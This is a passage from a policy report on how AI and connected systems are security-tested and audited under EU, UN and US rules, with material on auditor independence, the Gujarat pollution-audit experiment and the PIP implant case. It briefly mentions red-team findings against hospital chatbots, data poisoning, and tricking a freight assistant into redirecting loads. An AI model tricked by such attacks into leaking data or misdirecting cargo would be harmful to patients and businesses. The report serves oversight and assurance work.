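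The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the device's technical documentation, including the evidence on information security. It can demand further tests, but it doesn't have to attack the product itself. As section 1 defines these terms, its work is closer to auditing and certification than to red-teaming.

The 2017 text limits a certificate to five years and requires an audit of the manufacturer at least once a year, plus an unannounced one at least every five years. This timetable is stricter than the FDA's for tests after a device goes on sale. A notified body may not design, sell or give advice on the devices it assesses, but the manufacturer chooses it and pays its fees (section 8 describes cases in which notified bodies failed). The manufacturer receives the full report, and the authorities can demand it. A hospital can check that a certificate exists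 but normally doesn't see the evidence behind it.

The regulation covers AI as software and does not require a separate test for it. The AI Act will add requirements specific to AI, but not until 2028.

### Trucks under UN Regulation 155

Unlike the device rules, the vehicle rule requires officials or their appointed testers to examine an actual vehicle. The rule, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars, buses, trucks and trailers that contain at least one electronic control unit. According to Resillion's *What is UN 155?*, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States and China have not signed up to it.

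A vehicle manufacturer must pass an examination of its cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes it uses to identify risks, test vehicles and respond to attacks. It must also pass an examination for each vehicle type, a group of vehicles with essentially the same electronics and outside connections.

The examiner is either the national approval authority or a "technical service" appointed by the authority, which in some countries is a private testing company. Italy's Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility (2022) assigns the audit of the management system to a commission that the head of the approval authority appoints. Italy's technical services are offices of the ministry.

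For a vehicle type, the examiner checks the manufacturer's risk assessment, design measures and test results, then tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, either alone or with the manufacturer. The sample must focus on risks rated high in the assessment but may include others, so the examiner is less likely to test a risk that the manufacturer has underrated. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer overlooked any of the threats in the regulation's annex or did too little testing.

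The annex includes several threats relevant to freight companies. An attacker might falsify temperature readings for sensitive goods, unlock cargo doors remotely, send false messages to a truck or misuse the servers that communicate with it. None of these entries mentions AI. The listed threat closest to the attacks on driving software in section 6 is interference with sensors, but the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk. An examiner could therefore ask what a truck does when someone alters a stop sign, even though the annex doesn't list that attack.

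The certificate for the management system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must report at least yearly on new attacks and on whether its defences still work. It must also tell the authority about any change to a vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity, and the authority decides whether to order more tests. This addresses the problem from section 2 of results going out of date when the system changes, because the manufacturer can't decide alone that a security change is too small to need more tests.

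Approval authorities also check one another. Before granting its first approval, an authority must upload its methods and minimum standards to a secure database, where authorities in other countries can comment. It must also upload each approval and the supporting documents within 14 days. Other countries can challenge the decision, so a lenient authority is more likely to be noticed. Freight companies and the public don't have the same access to the database.

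The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval, but that the manufacturer has to manage risks from its suppliers. A company that supplies only the driving software would therefore meet the rule mainly through its contract with a truck maker.

The United States has no equivalent approval for trucks. Even the bill mentioned in section 6 would require a safety case rather than a security test.

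### Ports and ships in the United States

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) sets minimum cybersecurity requirements for US-flagged vessels, offshore facilities, and the port facilities that a 2002 maritime security law covers. It doesn't apply to foreign-flagged ships. The rule took effect on 16 July 2025, but operators have until 16 July 2027 to submit their plans for approval, according to PolicyRisk. Some operators may not have an approved plan to audit in late 2026.

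Professional Mariner's *Final rule details Coast Guard cybersecurity requirements* says that each operator must appoint a cybersecurity officer, who must arrange an annual audit of the operator's cybersecurity plan. The auditors may be the operator's own employees, but they must know how to carry out audits, have no regular cybersecurity duties at the site or ship they examine, and be independent of the measures under review. An IT manager therefore can't audit her own work, but a colleague from another terminal could, even though both work for the same company.

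The operator also needs a penetration test when it renews the plan, according to the National Law Review. Plans run for up to five years, so an operator whose first plan is approved in 2027 might not need a test until 2032, a long time for software that changes every few months. The operator must add the weaknesses found in the test to its security assessment, which the Coast Guard can inspect, but the rule doesn't make the results public.

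The requirements apply to critical information technology and operational technology, which controls physical equipment such as cranes. They cover AI that is part of such a system. An AI program that decides where cranes put containers could well qualify, but an auditor could check the passwords, backups and network controls in the plan without trying to mislead the program.

### The AI Act's two routes

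The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI. One is to protect the system against attacks, including AI-specific ones such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. Whether an outsider checks that protection depends on why the system counts as high-risk.

One group consists of AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products, according to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *High-risk AI systems* that the product's own law must also require an outside assessment, and gives the Medical Devices Regulation as an example.

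For medical devices, a notified body will check the AI Act's requirements during its ordinary assessment of the device. This avoids a second examination, but the notified body needs staff who understand AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets existing notified bodies assess AI if authorities have already checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment also created codes for the kinds of AI that a body may assess, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

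The AI Act lets a manufacturer skip an outside assessment if the law covering its product already allows it to rely on official technical standards instead, and if it also applies standards covering all the AI requirements. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI requirements it will relax where a product law already gives equal protection. It isn't yet clear how many of the AI Act's checks will apply in full to medical devices.

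The other group consists of uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, education and critical infrastructure. Of these, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need a notified body. For the other uses, including critical infrastructure, the developer carries out the "internal control" procedure set out in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which is a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. The developer checks its own quality system, technical documents and design process against the Act's requirements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

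The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", whichever route applies. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count. The Act sets no fixed interval for repeating an internal assessment, so how often one is repeated depends largely on how developers and authorities interpret "substantial".

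Adversarial testing is an explicit duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but they may use their own testers.

The 2026 amendment also requires the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. This could help a medical software company test a model it rents, but it doesn't give the same right to the hospital that buys the finished product.

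### Which infrastructure AI is covered

The critical infrastructure category covers only safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals and ports are not on this list. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway".

The European Commission classes an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, for example, as high-risk because it has a direct safety function. Under the 2026 amendment, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

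A haulier's assistant that assigns loads would probably fall outside this category, because it manages the company's deliveries rather than road traffic. An attacker could steal a load by tricking the assistant into redirecting it, but that risk would not make the assistant a safety component of anything on the list. AI that controls traffic signals is much more likely to qualify, but its developer would still do the assessment.

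A different entry in Annex III covers AI that decides the priority of emergency patients, including in hospitals. The developer would normally assess such a system internally, but if it is also a medical device that needs a notified body, the procedure in device law takes precedence. Two triage systems with similar functions could therefore get very different scrutiny.

The Commission can require outside assessment for more of the Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

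### Later dates and exempt systems

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

- Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- AI in regulated products, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

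Some products will face AI requirements through their own product laws rather than through a separate AI Act assessment. The amendment moved machinery, which includes many warehouse robots, into this group, and the Commission has to add matching requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. Motor vehicles were already in the group, so driverless trucks will face AI requirements through vehicle law.

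Older systems can escape the new duties. A developer that puts the first unit of a product model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without an AI Act assessment, unless it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could give manufacturers a reason to launch early or to avoid improving a product's design, although ordinary device law would still apply.

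### The hospital chatbot again

In the United States, the chatbot at the imaginary hospital in section 1 might not count as a medical device, in which case section 524B wouldn't apply. Even if section 524B did apply, the duty would fall on the manufacturer. None of the US rules described here would require the hospital to commission the red-team exercise that found the leak.

A European hospital's chatbot would be in a similar position. A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, lets national authorities order independent security audits of essential organisations, which can include large hospitals and transport companies. An auditor could examine the chatbot as part of the hospital's network, but the directive doesn't require the auditor to attack it. A bank with a comparable chatbot would at least undergo live red-team tests every few years, which might cover the chatbot.

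### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | What is examined | Who examines it, and how independent they are | How often | Who sees the result | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU finance) | Notice from an authority | Critical functions on live systems | External testers, or in-house ones within limits; an authority supervises | At least every 3 years, unless the authority changes this | Company and authorities | No |
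| FDA device rules (US) | Application to sell a connected device | Device and its connections | Manufacturer's staff or outsiders; the report states their independence | With the application; later tests according to risk | FDA | Not in section 524B; yes in separate draft guidance |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Sale of a device above the lowest risk class | Quality system and technical documents | Notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays | Certificate up to 5 years; yearly audits | Manufacturer and authorities | No, covered as software |
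| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a vehicle type | Management system, documents and a sample vehicle | Approval authority or its technical service | Management system every 3 years; yearly reports; checks after changes | Manufacturer and approval authorities | No, covered as part of the vehicle |
| Coast Guard rule (US) | Operating a covered ship or facility | Cybersecurity plan and critical systems | Auditors may be employees without cybersecurity duties there | Yearly audit; penetration test at plan renewal | Operator and Coast Guard | No, covered as part of critical systems |
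| AI Act, medical devices (from August 2028) | Sale of a device that needs outside assessment | AI requirements, within the device assessment | Usually a notified body | As device law requires, and after substantial modification | Manufacturer and authorities | Yes |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure (from December 2027) | Sale or first use of a listed safety component | Quality system, documents and design process | The developer itself | After substantial modification | Developer; authorities on request | Yes |

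## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Most of the rules in section 7 let a company choose its auditor, and the company usually pays. An auditor who wants more work from the company therefore has a reason to be lenient. The strongest evidence that this distorts results comes from pollution control in India. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors wrongly reported about 29% of pollution readings as legal. Most of those false reports disappeared once researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

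### Independence and the threats to it

An auditor is independent in fact if she can form an opinion free from bias and undue influence. She is independent in appearance if a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would agree that she is independent. ASIC's *Building trust* (2025), a review of financial auditors by Australia's companies regulator, treats both as legal duties. Appearance matters because a hospital that reads an audit report can't inspect the auditor's motives. If she owns shares in the vendor, the hospital can't tell from the report alone whether it is honest.

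ASIC defines five threats to independence, and each can arise in AI testing.

| Threat | What goes wrong | Example in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor's own interests sway her judgement | A testing firm softens a report to win next year's contract |
| Self-review | The auditor relies on her firm's earlier work without properly evaluating it | A firm designs a chatbot's filter, then tests whether it works |
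| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position until she loses objectivity | A tester helps the vendor sell the product under test |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | A developer's former engineer audits her old team |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | A vendor hints that it will sue over a bad report |

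The seat that Aurora's chief executive holds on his auditor's board (section 6) raises the familiarity threat, at least in appearance.

Even a nonprofit that charges nothing for its tests can have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside testers depend on AI developers for access to future models, so they may avoid findings that could lead developers to withhold that access.

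### Firms that sell both tests and fixes

Some security firms also sell filters or advice to repair the flaws they find. Such a firm gains from exaggerating a flaw before the sale and from reporting afterwards that the repair worked, so a hospital that gets both reports from the same firm could be misled by each.

A favorable audit report is more dangerous than an unfavorable one because it is harder to check. Others can repeat a successful attack, and Doctronic accepted that its chatbot had produced the unsafe text Mindgard reported. But when a firm reports that it found nothing, readers have to trust that it tried hard.

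Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. That would cost a small hospital more, since the people who found a flaw often know best how to fix it. A cheaper compromise is to let one firm find and fix the flaw and have somebody else retest it.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who measures its air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. Factories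 that reported a price paid about $480 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which made four changes:

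- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

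The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke. The colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings clustered just under the limit. They reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. An invented reading that narrowly passes is less likely to attract attention than one that looks too good.

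Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year, were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants in the new system. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-measurements.

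About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped.

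Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off more than 70% of the time when a plant's pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over. The worst polluters therefore faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but call these figures far from definitive.

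### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show what any one of them would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can take the extra money without auditing more carefully. If someone checks their work but the factory still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for them, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. A regulator that assigned AI auditors at random without making the other changes would be trying something the experiment didn't test.

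Some AI test results would be easy to recheck. Suppose an auditor reports no leaks in 200 trials of a particular attack on a hospital chatbot, and a second tester repeats the trials and finds ten leaks. If the leak rate was the same for both, the chance that all ten would fall in the second set is about one in a thousand. The regulator would have good reason to ask for the auditor's logs.

The search for new attacks is harder to recheck. A second tester who finds an attack that the auditor missed may simply be more inventive, so a bonus for accuracy could penalize auditors for bad luck. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that would help, in which the person paying for the reports randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could plant a known flaw in a test copy of the chatbot. This would show whether the auditor had worked carefully,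 but not whether she could find an unknown flaw.

A flat fee also suits factories better than AI systems, which vary more in size and complexity. An AI auditor may need weeks to understand a hospital's software. For complicated work such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

The experiment depended on a regulator that acted on at least the worst results. A hospital may feel much less pressure to improve if nobody outside it reads its audit. Gujarat's old system was also unusually bad, and regulators, auditors and factories had all told the researchers its reports were unreliable. AI auditors may be more honest to begin with, which would leave less room for improvement. The data cover only one industry's regulation in one state for two years, though Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every market for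 outside audits.

### The PIP breast implants

An outside certifier can also miss a fraud that its client's own records would have revealed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010. From late 2002, it filled many of them with an unapproved silicone gel to save money. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that certified PIP's quality system. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. An estimated 400,000 people were victims, mostly in Latin America.

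PIP deleted its purchases of the cheap gel from its records but didn't falsify the records of its purchases of the approved gel. They showed that PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors examined the purchasing department that November and again in later audits, but did not act on the discrepancy.

France's highest civil court ruled that the lower court was entitled to call this an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit (Cour de cassation, 2023). Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

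TÜV argued that the comparison was much harder than it sounded, because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, then match the quantities to stocks and production. It said a certifier had to do this only if there were signs of a problem. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine business records, but had to act on such signs. The French courts decided that the missing purchases were a sign of a problem.

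The case has taken years and is not a complete defeat for TÜV:

- In 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV had done nothing wrong. The Cour de cassation later quashed that decision.
- In February 2021, in another case, the same appeal court held TÜV liable. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) describes this as the first such decision by an appeal court.
- That May, the Paris appeal court awarded patients provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000, according to a summary on justice.fr (2021).
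- In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties and that its French subsidiary was liable too. It quashed the rest of the Aix ruling, including the order to pay damages, because the appeal court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. It sent those questions to a court in Lyon.
- In 2024, the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable, as Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, note.

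TÜV's lawyer complained that the courts were pursuing the company that checked PIP's procedures even though PIP had committed the fraud. PIP had gone into liquidation in 2010, and its founder died in 2019 after receiving a four-year sentence.

PIP hired TÜV, but in the 2023 ruling the court faulted TÜV for a lack of vigilance and did not find that it had sold a favourable result. Prescrire, a French medical journal, points to a close relationship between PIP and TÜV's French subsidiary, which mixed audit work with the financial side of the certification. A certifier that PIP hadn't chosen might have been more suspicious, but it could have missed the same discrepancy.

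AI auditors can do what TÜV failed to do and compare what the client says with a supplier's records. For example, a vendor might tell a hospital that its chatbot runs on a well-tested model, then quietly switch to a cheaper one. The model developer's bills would show which model the vendor had used.

### Five kinds of tester

Independence is only one of the qualities a tester needs, and it often comes at the expense of access.

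| Tester | Knowledge | Access | Who bears the cost | What outsiders learn | Main problem with incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Knows the system and staff best | Usually the most | The organisation | Usually little | Reluctance to criticise colleagues |
| Hired firm | Experience from many clients | What the contract allows | Usually the client | What the contract allows | Wants repeat business |
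| Sector body | Knows the industry's work | What members agree to | Members together | Can share results with all members | Large members may dominate |
| Government examiner | Varies with budget and pay | Can be compulsory | Taxpayers or a levy | Often little | Political pressure |
| Uninvited researcher | Varied, sometimes highly inventive | Public interface | The researcher | Often everything | Wants attention or customers |

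In-house teams can start before anyone else, and Bogen notes that searching for risks before release leaves time to fix them, unlike an outside audit after launch. A hospital's own staff can also test every update without negotiating a new contract. However, Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help by making it less risky for employees to report serious flaws outside the company.

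Accountancy firms are among those hoping to be hired. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants already have licences, professional standards and independence rules, and can add computer specialists to their teams. The accountants' own professional association published the article, so it is making a case for its members. The article predicts that work for developers will focus on how well a system functions, while work for deployers will focus more on governance. A hospital that hired such a firm might therefore get a thorough review of its AI governance but no red-teaming of its chatbot.

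The article also describes "scope negotiation", in which the vendor first considers its own risks to help determine the audit criteria. A vendor may know its risks best, but it can also steer the auditor away from a weakness. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria.

Sector bodies can spread the cost of a test among many members and share the results. But the members best equipped to run tests may compete with the companies whose products they examine, as CHAI's laboratories showed.

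Government examiners don't need to please a client, and the law can give them access that a company would refuse to others. But they don't always do better than private auditors. French inspectors caught PIP only more than seven years after the fraud began. Gujarat's High Court created the private audits because it believed government inspections had failed. Governments also have to compete with AI companies for experts. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has far less.

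### Uninvited researchers and the law

An uninvited researcher owes the company nothing and can publish unfavorable findings. Uninvited testing can also be more realistic. Brundage and colleagues explain that testers who get special treatment from a company can't find out how well it detects ordinary users who misuse its service. Researchers may have to break the terms of use to find out.

Researchers who do so can lose their accounts and may also face legal action. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Researchers who retrieve a real patient's record may also violate privacy law. A careful researcher may decide the risk isn't worth taking, especially if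 she has no employer to pay for a lawyer.

Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith under published rules, report flaws responsibly, and do not copy out or misuse sensitive data. If a dispute arose, the researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions.

Companies can do much of this without a new law. They can state publicly what outsiders may test, provide an address for reports and promise not to retaliate against testers. Such promises are common in computer security. A promise from a hospital's vendor would also have to cover the hospital and the model's developer, or either could still object.

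A hospital should be more cautious than an ordinary website about what it lets researchers do. It could offer them a staging copy like those in section 3 and exclude the live system from the safe harbour.

Hired auditors also want legal protection. A company could sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price, and auditors usually have much less money than AI developers. But an auditor with complete immunity would have less reason to be careful, and people hurt by a product might find that neither the developer nor the auditor was liable. Brundage and colleagues therefore reject blanket immunity. The women who sued TÜV could do so only because the law held the certifier responsible for its own negligence.

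### Disclosure, rotation and cooling-off periods

The simplest remedy is for auditors to disclose their financial ties to the client. Brundage and colleagues also want:

- no payment that depends on the result;
- no direct shares in the client for lead auditors, and disclosure of any held by other team members;
- a cooling-off period before someone moves between an AI company and a firm that audits it, in either direction;
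- a limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client.

Other fields typically limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client to 10% or 15%, so an auditor needs at least seven to ten clients. That may be impossible for a firm that audits only the most advanced AI developers, because there are so few of them. A firm that tests hospital or freight software could meet the limit more easily because it has many more potential clients.

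Rules like these can fail if nobody enforces them. ASIC selected 48 auditors whose work showed signs of possible conflicts and found that 15 had likely breached clear, long-standing rules. Nine couldn't show that they had rotated off clients when required, five had prohibited relationships, and one had provided a prohibited service. ASIC had asked auditors in advance to report their own breaches, but none of the 15 did so before its inquiries began. Because ASIC deliberately chose risky cases, the figures don't show how common breaches are among all auditors.

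Gujarat had rotation and certification too, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. Disclosure also leaves the hospital to work out how much a conflict has affected the findings. It is still worth requiring, because it costs little and a buyer who knows about a conflict can at least ask for a second opinion.

### Changing who pays

A bigger change would be to stop clients from choosing and paying their auditors. Brundage and colleagues say the money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

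Insurers want accurate audits because underestimating the losses they cover could cost them money. But some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and an insurer has no financial reason to investigate harm it won't pay for. Customers such as Loblaw (section 6) have a stronger reason to want accurate audits, but they may keep the results to themselves.

A levy would come closest to the Gujarat system. If 1,000 hospitals each paid $2,000 a year, the fund would have $2 million, enough for six product audits at $300,000 each, with $200,000 left for rechecks. A regulator could draw the auditor for each product at random from a list of qualified firms, so that it couldn't favour its friends or choose a firm known to be lenient.

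### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

A random draw works only if every firm on the list is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation at several levels, with separate endorsements for skills such as cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit team, so newcomers could gain experience. Singapore's accreditation of testing firms (section 3) is an early example.

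ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains the general impartiality rules for certifying management systems. Those rules require a certifier to check continually for conflicts of interest and deal with any it finds. They also bar it from offering consultancy on management systems. A certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited.

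These rules address self-review well but self-interest less well, because the client still chooses the certifier and pays its fee. ISO/IEC 17021-1 identifies this payment as a potential threat to impartiality.

### A body that audits the auditors

Accreditation mostly shows that a firm was competent when it applied. Someone still has to check whether its later audits are any good. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board, a private nonprofit, has legal powers to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Companies still hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for requiring companies to rotate auditors, but the reform that created the board didn't include this.

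Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. One of its methods would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This resembles the re-measurements in Gujarat, and it would be particularly useful for AI because a reader can't tell from a clean report how thoroughly the auditor looked for problems.

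Until such a body exists, testers are writing their own rules. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires testers to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the results. The forum could make these terms normal in contracts.

### Cost, scarce experts and capture

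Better audits cost more. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the usual price, partly because the usual price didn't cover the work. AI audits are far more expensive, and Brundage and colleagues concede that small start-ups might drop a product because they can't afford an audit. Sharing the cost of each product's audit among its users would help. Randomly rechecking one audit in five adds only a fifth to the total cost, even if each recheck costs as much as the original audit.

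There may also be too few experts to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialist organisations that evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of the field's experts own shares in AI companies, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people. They suggest letting recent employees of these companies do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor, and training academics to join audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the experiment's first year, but choosing an auditor at random achieves little if only three firms qualify. However, much of a hospital audit, such as checking permissions and logs, requires ordinary security skills that are much easier to find.

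Large companies could also capture the system. Big AI developers can send staff to every standards meeting, and big audit firms can afford accreditation fees that a small testing company can't. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both industries significant representation on the oversight board, draw its funding from varied sources and let several governments appoint members. They also want a large pool of auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market can have an advantage, because a well-known firm has more reputation to lose, but that even this hasn't kept reporting reliable in the United States.

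Some of the people who wrote the proposal could benefit if more companies had to buy audits or insurance. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which all offer evaluations or testing, and of the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. The paper lists these affiliations with a note that they don't imply the employers' endorsement. But several of its recommendations, such as limits on income from one client and inspections of auditors' work, would make business harder for testing firms. It would still help lawmakers to get advice from people who don't sell audits when deciding how many to require.
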